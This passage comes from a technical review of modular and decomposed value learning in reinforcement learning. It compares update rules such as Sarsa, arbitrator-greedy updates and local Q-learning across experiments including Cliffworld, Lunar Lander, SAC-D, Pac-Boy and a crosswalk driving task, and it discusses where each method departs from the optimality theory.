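The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from economics discourages exaggeration while letting the arbitrator add up values. Each module pays the amount by which its report lowers the total reported value for the others. If module 2 reports 8, it changes the choice from goal 1 to goal 2, which lowers module 1's value by 1. Module 2 therefore pays 1 to gain 0.8 and would do better to report the truth. The mechanism makes truthful reporting the best strategy for a single decision with fixed values. In Q-decomposition, a module's values also depend on the arbitrator's later choices, which future reports can influence, so charging for each decision separately doesn't guarantee that truthful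 reporting is best over a whole task.

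## Experiments in which modules see the full state

In theory, full-state modules that follow the arbitrator match a single learner. Experiments close to these conditions can test whether the agent finds the optimal policy and how accurate its component values are. They can't show any saving from smaller tables.

Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains, which Laroche and colleagues identify as racing and scheduling. Later papers cite the 2003 work mainly for its theory. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), for example, cites it for the decomposed form of Sarsa.

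### Cliffworld

In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three kinds of modules in Cliffworld, a small grid task. One agent used Sarsa modules, one used the arbitrator-greedy update, and one used local Q-learning, which they call HRA after van Seijen and colleagues' Hybrid Reward Architecture. Each agent can move in four directions, and a move into the edge of the grid leaves it where it is. The reward depends on the contents of the agent's cell and has four types, each with its own module.

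| Reward type | Reward | Ends the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | −10 | Yes |
| Monster | −20 in the text, −2 in the caption of the map | Yes |
| Gold | 10 | Not listed as doing so |
| Treasure | 1 for the upper one, 15 for the lower one | Yes |

The best policy is to go around a range of cliffs and follow it to the lower treasure, avoiding the monster. The conflicting figures for the monster probably don't affect this policy, because an agent that meets the monster receives a penalty and loses the treasure in either case, but they affect how large an error in the monster module's values could be.

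Each module is a linear network with one output per action. Its input is a list with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other cell, so each weight acts like one entry in a table. The discount factor is 0.99. Exploration falls from 90% to 10% during training and then stays there.

The setup's one departure from the convergence theorems is that the modules use Adam, an optimizer that adapts each weight's step size to that weight's recent gradients. Two modules can therefore learn at different rates from the same step.

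Juozapaitis and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it at intervals in ten games. The Sarsa modules and the arbitrator-greedy modules learned the optimal policy, which they checked against an exact solution, but local Q-learning did not.

To measure the accuracy of the learned component values, they used the known rules of the grid to calculate the exact component values of each agent's greedy policy at various points in training. They averaged the absolute differences between the exact and learned values. This average fell almost to zero for both rules that follow the arbitrator but stayed large for local Q-learning.

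The result for Sarsa is better than the theory predicts. Sarsa modules learn the values of the exploring policy, and with 10% exploration over four actions, an agent beside a cliff steps off it 2.5% of the time. It then takes the 10-point penalty and loses a treasure worth up to 15, so each cell along the cliff should lower the learned value by about 0.6. An error of this size may look small on a graph scaled to fit the errors of local Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that their experiments show how Sarsa's values can produce unintuitive explanations, but neither of their case studies includes an example.

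### Why the agent pushes against the wall

The local Q-learner gets stuck in a cell directly below a treasure. Moving up would collect the treasure and end the episode, but the agent keeps moving right into the wall until the episode times out. Its treasure module gives similar values to all four actions. Its gold module gives higher values to the three actions that don't end the episode, because it calculates them as if the agent could still fetch the gold afterwards.

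If this is the treasure worth 15, the module values for moving up sum to 15. Pushing against the wall delays the treasure by one step, which lowers the treasure module's value to 14.85. If the nearest gold bar is ten moves away, the gold module's value for the push is $10 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 9.04$, for a sum of about 23.9. Any gold value above 0.15 makes the push look better, and a bar 400 moves away would still add about 0.18. Under either of the other rules, the gold module learns that the agent will take the treasure next, so its value for pushing is 0.

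The paper doesn't say what happens to a gold bar after the agent reaches it, which matters for the full-state condition. If the bar disappeared, the modules would need to know whether it was still there, but their only input is the agent's position. If it stayed, the agent could presumably step off it and back on, earning 10 points every other move. That would total about 500 points, far more than any treasure is worth. The reported results make most sense if reaching gold also ends the episode, but this is a guess.

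### Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues repeated the comparison in Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent lands a rocket by firing one of three engines or doing nothing. They divided the reward into eight components. Four are a crash penalty of 100, a landing bonus of 100 and separate penalties for fuel used by the main and side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which guide the agent's learning and depend on the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground. This test used neural networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 units, instead of tables.

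The agents whose modules follow the arbitrator learned to land consistently. The local Q-learner got steadily worse, and it crashed by toppling over or flying out of the frame. Comparing its component values showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing avoided penalties such as the fuel cost. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that it ends the episode quickly to avoid further penalties.

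The illusion of control can also explain this behaviour. The crash module assigns little penalty to doing nothing now, because it assumes it can fire the engine on the next step. The fuel module assigns a penalty to firing now and assumes it will never have to fire later. Their summed values therefore favour doing nothing at every step until a crash is unavoidable.

The comparison in Lunar Lander is less clear-cut because the local Q-learner also assigned large positive values to components that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, which can push some values slightly above zero early in training. The update targets then use these values, which amplifies the error. Some of the failure in Lunar Lander may therefore come from the optimizer, whereas the illusion of control fully explains the behaviour at the wall in Cliffworld.

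Juozapaitis and colleagues also used the component values to explain the successful agents' choices. To explain a choice between two actions, they look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose firing the main engine instead of doing nothing gains 4 points for speed, 3 for distance from the pad and 1 for avoiding a crash, but loses 5 for fuel. Speed and distance together gain 7, which is more than 5, so the explanation includes only those two and omits the crash component.

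In the experiment, explanations of this kind consisted almost entirely of shaping rewards, even close to the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most. This isn't an error under the optimality theorem, but a designer who cares mainly about safe landings would want to know about it and couldn't see it from the summed values alone.

### Divided critics for continuous actions

An arbitrator can compare the sums for four actions, but a robot's motor can apply any force within a range, so there are infinitely many actions to compare. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by learning a critic, which estimates action values, and an actor, a policy network that learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

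MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), divided the critic of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that gives the actor a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Their version, SAC-D, has one critic output for each reward component and another for the bonus. In each critic update, the current actor draws a next action, and every output moves towards its own reward plus its own discounted value for that action. The actor then learns from the sum of the outputs. It takes the arbitrator's place, and the critic update works like Sarsa with a freshly drawn next action.

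SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates to counteract overestimation. The first version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each component separately. Suppose the first critic estimates the values of two components as 5 and 1, and the second estimates them as 2 and 3. The critics' sums are 6 and 5, so SAC would use 5, but the separate minimums are 2 and 1, which sum to only 3. This error is similar to the one in local Q-learning, but it leads to underestimates because it takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The corrected version uses all the component values from the critic with the lower sum.

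Another version adds CAGrad, which balances the components' gradients to maximize the improvement of the component that improves least. This helps when one component has much larger errors than the others.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested all the versions in eight simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots, with ten training runs per task. They kept the SAC settings that other researchers had published. The rewards had between two and nine components. The speeds in the table come from one of the walking tasks.

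| Critic | Performance compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, undivided | | 174 |
| SAC-D, separate minimums | Significantly worse overall | Not reported |
| SAC-D, corrected | Similar or slightly worse, except in one task | 142 |
| SAC-D, corrected, with CAGrad | Slightly better overall, with a wider spread | 26 |

As the theory would predict, dividing the critic therefore brought no general gain in performance. It also slowed training, with the corrected version running about 18% fewer steps per second than SAC and the version with CAGrad about 85% fewer. It does give the designer a separate value for each component.

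The exception was Ant, a four-legged walking robot, where the corrected version did much worse than SAC. Episodes in Ant rarely end early, so the critic has few examples to learn from when they do. An early end cuts off both the reward for moving forward and the penalty for using the motors. If the critic expected 30 more points for moving and −20 for the motors, the squared error for the sum is $10^2 = 100$, but the squared errors for the components add up to $30^2 + 20^2 = 1{,}300$. MacGlashan and colleagues found that these large errors destabilised learning. SAC-D came much closer to SAC when they removed early endings from the task. CAGrad also improved its performance.

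In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, by contrast, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles, SAC-D with CAGrad clearly outperformed SAC. Training and data collection ran in parallel, so the algorithm with slower updates might have had more fresh data per update. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one update per environment step, and SAC-D still did better after a million updates. Learning several predictions at once may help a neural network find useful features, which a table can't do. However, the result comes from one task, and MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

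### Faults that the component values reveal

MacGlashan and colleagues also found that the usual inputs in Lunar Lander don't contain the full state. The simulator gives the landing bonus many steps after touchdown, and the inputs stay constant in between. The critic therefore receives the same inputs whether the bonus is one step away or twenty.

They held the policy fixed and trained two new models to predict the landing bonus, one with an added input for the time since the rocket stopped moving and one without it. On 200 successful landings, adding the input reduced the typical error over the last 25 steps from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual returns from 0.521 to 0.996. Juozapaitis and colleagues' version of the task probably lacked the same information, since their list of inputs doesn't include this time either. All modules had the same inputs, though,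 so the omission doesn't favour one update rule over another.

The crash component's values also rose above zero, although a crash can only bring a penalty. Capping the values at zero made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy, so the error did little harm in this case.

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the component values showed why some agents learned to stand still. Early in training the robot falls often and rarely walks, so the penalty for falling dominates its choices. Gradually raising the weight of this penalty from 0.01 to 1 led to significantly more forward movement in the first 200,000 updates. When the designer changes a weight, the weighted sum of the component values immediately gives the current policy's value for the new total reward. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this sum doesn't predict how much reward the agent will get after it adapts to the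 new weights.

To find out which component dominates, they measure each component's influence, which they define as the change in the critic's gradient when they leave that component out. With a weight $w_i$ and a scaling constant $\lambda$, this simplifies to

$$I_i = \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_a Q - \nabla_a (Q - w_i Q_i)\big\| = \lambda\,\big\| w_i \nabla_a Q_i \big\|$$

Influence is therefore the steepness of the component's own value around the chosen action. If only two components matter and the action is at a peak of their sum, their slopes cancel exactly, so both have the same influence, even though removing one might change the best action much more than removing the other. Still, the results in Lunar Lander match the 2019 finding. Across ten runs, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

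### Later and larger applications

Since 2022, researchers have used divided values in larger tasks, often without the plain sum that the theorem requires. Some use them to produce explanations. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), a robot chooses a pixel in a camera image as its action. Each reward component has its own network, and all the networks update towards the pixel with the highest summed value. The paper describes this as equivalent to training on the summed reward, but with separate neural networks the match is approximate.

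*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the code of an existing reward function so that the function returns its components separately. This saves the designer work, and comparing the components' sum with the original reward at every step would expose mistakes in the rewritten code.

In robot control, several systems divide the critic but combine the results in other ways. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, handling objects and footstep timing. It normalises each critic's estimates before adding them, so the policy does not learn from the plain sum.

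*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives some components priority. When two components' gradients conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that opposes the other. At a policy that is best for the sum of two components, their gradients are equal and opposite, so the method removes the lower-priority one entirely. Training then follows the remaining gradient and moves the policy away from the optimum of the sum. The designer may want this, but the 2003 theorem doesn't apply to it.

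*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) trains a physical robot with one critic output for the task and another for grasping. The arm and the gripper have separate actors, each of which maximises a weighted combination of these outputs. The actors share one total reward only if they use the same weights. Otherwise they maximise different totals, and no single sum defines a global optimum.

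*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) keeps the plain sum. Its agent has to reach a series of goals, and its critic evaluates one goal at a time and adds the results, so one small network can handle a series of any length. The paper derives that the sum is exact, assuming that rewards are additive and that the agent can reach each goal independently of the others. If the other goals affect how the agent pursues the current one, a critic that sees only the current goal lacks part of the state.

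The largest of these applications is *DriveZero* (2026), a self-driving system from Xiaomi that trained its driving policy in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Its critic has one output per reward term, and the outputs sum to the total return. The reward also includes six scores for driving quality, which the system multiplies so that the car has to do well on all of them. Because these scores are multiplied rather than added, six outputs that each predicted one score would not sum to the return.

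During training, the policy learns mainly from actual returns. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as a case where component values are less informative about the agent's decisions. The summed critic affects the choice of actions more directly once the policy is driving. The system samples several actions, simulates a few steps after each and adds the critic's estimate of what follows. It replaces the policy's choice only if another action scores higher by a fixed margin. In a standard driving simulation, this search raised the average score from 93.01 to 93.57. The improvement suggests that the summed values are accurate enough to help choose actions, but an undivided critic might have produced the same gain.

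## Experiments in which modules see only part of the state

GM-Sarsa adds up the values of Sarsa modules that each see only part of the state, so the optimality theorem doesn't cover it. It can still learn faster than a single learner. Simpkins and Isbell report that in 2003 Sprague and Ballard found that it outperformed a single Q-learning or Sarsa agent in the bunny world.

This advantage probably comes from limited training. With enough experience, a single Sarsa learner with a full table reaches the optimal policy for the total reward, which no sum of modules can beat. But each state in a module's smaller table gets 25 times as many visits on average as a state in the full table, so the module's values become useful much sooner.

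According to Simpkins and Isbell, both 2003 papers also found that a summing arbitrator worked better with Sarsa modules than with Q-learning modules. Other researchers have since used GM-Sarsa to control robots, schedule maintenance in the petroleum industry and plan interactive stories. In each case a single team wrote all the modules and could give them comparable reward scales.

### A wolf penalty ten times larger

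Simpkins and Isbell used the bunny world to test what happens when the modules' reward scales are not comparable. They trained GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q, first with the original rewards and then with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by 10. In Arbi-Q, the arbitrator learns which module to follow. At 100 points during training, they paused learning and measured the greedy policy's average score per step. The table shows the rewards and the score for each event.

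| Event | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Score | Sum with wolf rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneventful step | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Finding food | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meeting the wolf | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | 0 | −10.1 |

GM-Sarsa and Arbi-Q reached similar scores with the original rewards. With the changed rewards, GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before. Simpkins and Isbell conclude that adding values works less well when reward scales are incomparable.

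However, the change also gave GM-Sarsa a different objective. Unless the wolf and the food are in the same cell, the original rewards and the score are related by

$$\text{score} = 0.5 + \frac{r_{\text{food}} + r_{\text{wolf}}}{2.2}$$

An agent that maximises the original sum therefore also maximises the score, apart from the effect of discounting. In the score, meeting the wolf cancels out one meal. After the change, meeting the wolf cancels out ten meals, because it lowers the reward by 11 compared with an uneventful step, while a meal still raises it by 1.1.

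Suppose a bold policy finds 200 meals and meets the wolf 10 times in 1,000 steps, while a careful one finds 150 meals and meets the wolf twice. The bold policy has the higher average score, 0.595 against 0.574. Under the changed rewards, the careful policy is better: it earns 143 more than 1,000 uneventful steps would, while the bold policy earns 110 more. An agent that maximises the changed sum should therefore choose the careful policy and get the lower average score.

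The drop is therefore consistent with the theorem, under which full-state modules could show the same drop. It doesn't confirm the theorem, because these modules see only local state and errors in their values may cause some of the drop. Training a single learner on the changed sum would separate the effect of that change from the effect of those errors. Simpkins and Isbell ran single learners but left them out of the published comparison.

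Arbi-Q had an advantage in this test, because its arbitrator's reward was the score in both runs, and the size of the modules' values doesn't affect the arbitrator's choices.

The worked example in Simpkins's dissertation doesn't explain the measured drop, because the example multiplies the food module's rewards, which makes the bunny reckless, while the experiment multiplied the wolf module's rewards, which should make it timid. In the example's situation, the experiment's change would make the sums −3.2 for moving right, towards the wolf, and 10.12 for moving left, so the bunny would still correctly move left. Any loss has to come from other situations, where the bunny passes up food it could have reached at an acceptable risk.

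### Pac-Boy

A table for the full state was feasible in the bunny world, but not in Pac-Boy, the maze game that Laroche and colleagues used in 2017. The maze has 76 positions. Pac-Boy always starts in the same one, and each of the other 75 holds a fruit with a probability of 50%. Two ghosts move at random. A fruit gives a reward of 1 and touching a ghost gives −10, and the game ends when the last fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The number of states is

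$$76 \times 2^{75} \times 76^2 \approx 10^{28}$$

The agent has one module for each possible fruit and one for each ghost. A fruit module takes only Pac-Boy's position as input and is active only while its fruit exists. A ghost module takes the positions of Pac-Boy and its ghost, and the two ghost modules share a table. With four actions, the tables have 45,904 entries in total.

Laroche and colleagues compared four kinds of modules with two single learners. Each agent trained for a million steps, divided into 50 periods, with 80 test games after each. Collecting all the fruit without touching a ghost gives 37.5 points on average, and moving at random gives about −80.

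| Agent | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear Q-learner | Not stated | Slightly worse than local Q-learning at 0.9 |
| Single neural network (DQN) | Not stated | Far from optimal, sometimes touches ghosts |
| Local Q-learning | 0.9 | Stops moving in the middle of the maze |
| Local Q-learning | 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Values of a random policy | 0.9 | Better than DQN, but rarely collects all the fruit |
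| Arbitrator-greedy update | 0.9 | Near-optimal after 10 of the 50 periods |

The linear Q-learner received the same 17,252 binary features as the modules, so it could represent any summed values that they could. But it learned from the error of the sum, and each update spread that one error over all the active features, about 39 at the start of a game. Each module learned from the error in its own reward. Learning from the error of the sum gave the better policy in the junction example, but separate rewards were much more useful in Pac-Boy. The modules' small tables therefore don't fully explain their success.

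With a discount factor of 0.9, local Q-learning got stuck in an attractor. Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, then dodged it perfectly. The illusion of control does little harm when a ghost is near, probably because the penalty of 10 outweighs the fruit and the ghost module actually decides the next move.

With four actions, the theory rules out attractors for discount factors below 1/3. A discount factor of 0.4 is above this limit, but Laroche and colleagues argue that an attractor traps the agent only if some action keeps it there. In Pac-Boy, the agent can stay in place only by pushing against a wall, so there can be fruit in at most three directions, which raises the limit to 1/2. At 0.4, the agent mostly heads for the nearest fruit, which is close to the best plan in this maze. This agent also finished games about 20 steps sooner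 than the arbitrator-greedy agent and trained slightly faster.

### Noise and the last fruits

The ranking changed when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every module's reward at every step. The arbitrator-greedy agent did better with noise of standard deviation 0.1 than the local Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.4 did with noise of standard deviation 0.01.

The low discount factor can explain this result. A fruit that Pac-Boy reaches on the tenth move is worth $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ at a discount factor of 0.9, but only $0.4^9 \approx 0.0003$ at 0.4. With the modules' constant learning rate of 0.1, noise of 0.01 makes a table entry fluctuate by at least 0.0023, about nine times the smaller value. Learning rates that shrink over time would reduce these fluctuations.

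The test shows that the arbitrator-greedy update works at a discount factor high enough to make distant fruit stand out from the noise, while local Q-learning stalls at that discount factor. It doesn't show that the update itself resists noise, because the update rule and the discount factor were changed together.

The arbitrator-greedy agent had trouble with the last few fruits. Laroche and colleagues don't explain why, but local state is a likely cause. A fruit module's state doesn't include how many other fruits are left, so its value is an average over crowded and nearly empty mazes. If Pac-Boy can reach the last fruit on the sixth move, that fruit should be worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. But if the agent usually reached it on the twentieth move, after collecting others on the way, the module would have learned a value near $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$. A small expected penalty from the ghosts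 could then outweigh the fruit's learned value.

Modules that learned the values of a random policy also failed to finish, because they overestimated the danger from distant ghosts. One sentence in the paper attributes this overestimate to the arbitrator-greedy agent. That seems to be a slip, because the same passage says the problem led van Seijen and colleagues, who had used random-policy modules, to rescale values according to the number of fruits left.

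Van Seijen and colleagues applied such modules to Ms. Pac-Man, dividing the game into hundreds of subtasks. Laroche and colleagues write that the method beat one of the hardest Atari games. The game is too large to solve exactly, so its scores can't show how far the policy is from the optimum. Pac-Boy is more useful for measuring that gap because its maximum score is known.

Pac-Boy may be an easy test of whether modules with local state converge. The ghosts move at random and each fruit stays in place, so a fruit module's errors come only from not knowing where the agent will go next. A game whose hidden objects affected each other more strongly would be a harder test.

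### When the agent receives only a total reward

In Pac-Boy and the bunny world, the designer gives each module its own reward. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, study an agent that receives only the total reward. Their Sarsa modules have local state, and the arbitrator picks actions at random, with higher probabilities for actions with higher summed values. Each module estimates its share of the reward using the sum of the other active modules' estimated rewards.

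A simple update that uses this information subtracts the other modules' estimates from the total reward $G$ and moves the module's own estimate $\hat r_i$ towards the remainder:

$$\hat r_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\hat r_i + \beta\Big(G - \sum_{k \ne i} \hat r_k\Big)$$

Suppose three modules have true rewards of 3, 5 and 4, their estimates start at 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. If only modules 1 and 2 are ever active, both of their estimates rise to 4 and stay there. The estimates add up to the correct total of 8, but each one is wrong.

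If the agent instead works on each pair of goals in turn, the totals are 8, 7 and 9, and only one set of shares fits all three. The estimates are 5.5, 5.75 and 3.25 after one pass through the pairs and about 3.20, 4.89 and 4.11 after three, and they continue towards 3, 5 and 4. Rothkopf and Ballard likewise conclude that varied task combinations help the modules learn. They tested their method on a foraging task and on a simulated person walking along a pavement, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles. In these simulations, the method divided the reward correctly and quickly, even with noisy measurements.

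Wrong shares of the reward wouldn't matter for modules that see the full state and always work together, because the optimality proof requires only that the component rewards add up to the total. They become harmful when the designer reuses a module in another combination. For example, if the estimates for modules 1 and 3 were 4 each, the agent would expect 8 from goals that are worth 7.

The simulated person also has to look at an object to know where it is, and can look at only one thing at a time. A module that hasn't had its turn becomes less certain of even its own part of the state. Rothkopf and Ballard describe a rule under which the person looks wherever the expected loss from uncertainty is largest. Suppose an obstacle is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the penalty is 10 for a collision and 2 for stopping. Without looking, the best choice is to stop, because picking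 a side has an expected penalty of 5. After looking, the person can pass without a penalty, so looking reduces the expected penalty from 2 to 0. In their comparison, this rule did better than taking turns or looking at random.

### Sarsa modules trained alone

Sarsa learns the values of whichever policy controls the agent during training. In *Global Policy Construction in Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Song and Ballard (2015) separately trained modules for collecting prizes, avoiding obstacles and escaping a predator. Each module controlled the agent while it trained, so it learned the values of its own policy rather than those of the combined agent. When an arbitrator later adds the stored values, the illusion of control returns, because each module's values assume that the module will choose all later actions.

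The modules also had different discount factors: 0.7 for prizes, 0.1 for the predator and 0 for obstacles. These agents therefore departed from the theorem's conditions in three ways, including their local state and different discount factors. The low discount factors for the two dangers limit the harm from these departures, because those modules give little or no weight to rewards beyond the next move.

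Zhang and colleagues compared three arbitrators. The first adds the modules' values. The second follows the module whose values have the largest standard deviation across actions. The third gives each module's highest-valued action a number of votes equal to that module's standard deviation.

Following a single module can discard useful information. Suppose an obstacle is directly to the left and a prize is two steps up. The obstacle module's values are −10 for left and 0 for the other three moves, with a standard deviation of 4.33. The prize module's values are 7 for up and 3.43 for every other move, with a standard deviation of about 1.55. An arbitrator that follows the obstacle module has no basis for choosing up over right or down, but the sum of the two modules' values is highest for up.

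The agents had to collect all the prizes on a 9-by-9 grid within 250 steps, on 1,000 random maps at each of 21 levels of difficulty. All three succeeded more often and took fewer steps than an agent that moved at random and one that looked only one step ahead. These are weak baselines, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to compare the agents with other methods for large state spaces. The results show that modules that see only part of the state can be good enough for a simple task, but not how far they fall short of the optimal policy.

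A later method adds modules during learning when it detects new goals. Xue and Alexandre (2022), in *Developmental Modular Reinforcement Learning*, report that it performed better than earlier modular methods in a grid world with several goals. This comparison doesn't measure how far the method was from an optimal policy.

### Correcting the sum afterwards

Separately trained modules can serve as a starting point for learning the full task. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* keeps the modules' values fixed and adds a correction $\delta$, which a neural network computes from the full state:

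$$Q(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j(s_j,a) + \delta(s,a)$$

The network learns by Q-learning on the corrected sum, with the total reward. Its target takes the maximum after summing, as the optimality proof requires. In the two-goal example, local Q-learning gives waiting a value of 1.62 instead of 0.9, so the correct $\delta$ is −0.72 for waiting and 0 for both goals.

If $\delta$ were a table over the full state, the method would be ordinary Q-learning that starts from the modules' sum instead of zeros, and it would converge to the optimal values. This guarantee doesn't hold for a neural network, and according to the paper, the correction could get stuck or even harm performance during training.

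The first test is a fishery, with a reward definition taken from Russell and Zimdars, so it is probably the 2003 domain that Laroche and colleagues call scheduling. Ten boats fish in separate regions, and each season a commissioner lets each boat take 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the fish in its region. The remaining fish breed and spread evenly over all the regions. If each boat takes too much, the shared stock collapses in a "tragedy of the commons".

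The stock grows by at most about 65% a season. The boats catch 98% of what they are allowed, so under a 50% limit the stock shrinks to at most 84% of its previous size each season, and the fish die out. A 30% limit is sustainable. The table gives averages over 100 simulations.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Every boat takes 10% | 8.47 |
| Every boat takes 30% | 12.47 |
| Sum of separately trained values | 12.62 |
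| Ten networks trained together on the full state | 13.7 |
| Sum with correction | 13.9 |

The separately trained values avoided the tragedy of the commons but barely beat the fixed limit of 30%. They may have avoided it because a module that trains alone benefits from all the fish it spares, as the boats do collectively when they all catch less.

The corrected policy performs only slightly better than the ten networks. According to the paper, the correction needed only 60,000 samples from the full task, compared with 160,000 for the networks, but training the single-boat values took another 100,000, so the total was the same. The correction therefore has an advantage in training only if single-boat samples are easier to collect or the values already exist. The experiment also doesn't test the Sarsa modules of 2003, which each learn from their own component of the reward, because the networks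 trained together all received the total reward.

### A car that counts its reward ten times

In the second test from *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, a car approaches a crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians, some hidden behind an obstacle. The car receives 1 for getting past and −1 for hitting someone. Each module sees the car and one pedestrian, and computes its values as if there were no other pedestrians. One arbitrator adds the modules' values, and another uses the lowest module value for each action. Each method could use a million samples, and the corrected methods used half of theirs on a single pedestrian. The table shows the average crossing time of the fastest policy that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations.

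| Method | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Lowest value | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Single learner (DQN) | 10.70 s | |

The modules' rewards don't add up to the total, because every module receives its own reward of 1 when the car gets past. With ten pedestrians, the sum counts a safe crossing ten times and a collision with one person once. So the fact that using the lowest value did better than adding the values doesn't necessarily count against adding.

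Suppose driving on has a 40% chance of hitting one of the ten pedestrians, while braking leads to a safe crossing worth 0.9 because of the delay. The true value of driving on is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The module for the endangered pedestrian gives that value, but the other nine give 1 each, so the sum is 9.2. The sum for braking is only 9, so an arbitrator that compares sums drives on. An arbitrator that compares the lowest module value for each action brakes, because the lowest value is 0.2 for driving on and 0.9 for braking.

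The comparison is therefore weak evidence about sums of properly divided rewards. A designer could divide them properly by giving the reward for crossing to one module and only the collision penalties to the others. The double counting may also explain why the correction helped the sum less, because the network had to undo a larger error.

Zero collisions in 1,000 simulations is weak evidence that a policy is safe. A policy that hits someone in 0.2% of crossings would still pass this test about 13% of the time. The researchers also chose each method's fastest policy from a search over many training settings, which favours lucky results.

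### How the advantage changes with training

The same paper varied the training budget in the crosswalk task. It compared the corrected sum, a single DQN learner, and a value decomposition network, which trains local functions together on the error of their sum. With little training, both decomposition methods clearly beat the single learner, and the corrected sum was usually best. As the budget grew, all three approached the optimal result.

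Decomposition therefore sped up learning in this task, but the advantage shrank with more experience. The error of an uncorrected sum doesn't shrink in the same way, because the values of separately trained modules are still computed as if each module chose every later action, and local state still omits information. In the bunny world, a table for the full state is feasible, so a designer who has time for long training and still uses decomposition gives up the guarantee of global optimality for a temporary gain. Pac-Boy has $10^{28}$ states, too many for any amount of training to fill such a table, so the guarantee was never available there.

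Part of the speed comes from simpler values rather than smaller tables. In the earlier test by Laroche and colleagues with 1,000 labelled states, the local values were the easiest to learn even though every network saw the whole grid. A third target, the smallest number of moves needed to collect all the fruit, was even harder to learn than the optimal values. With few samples, a less accurate target that the network can learn may therefore work better than the optimal values.
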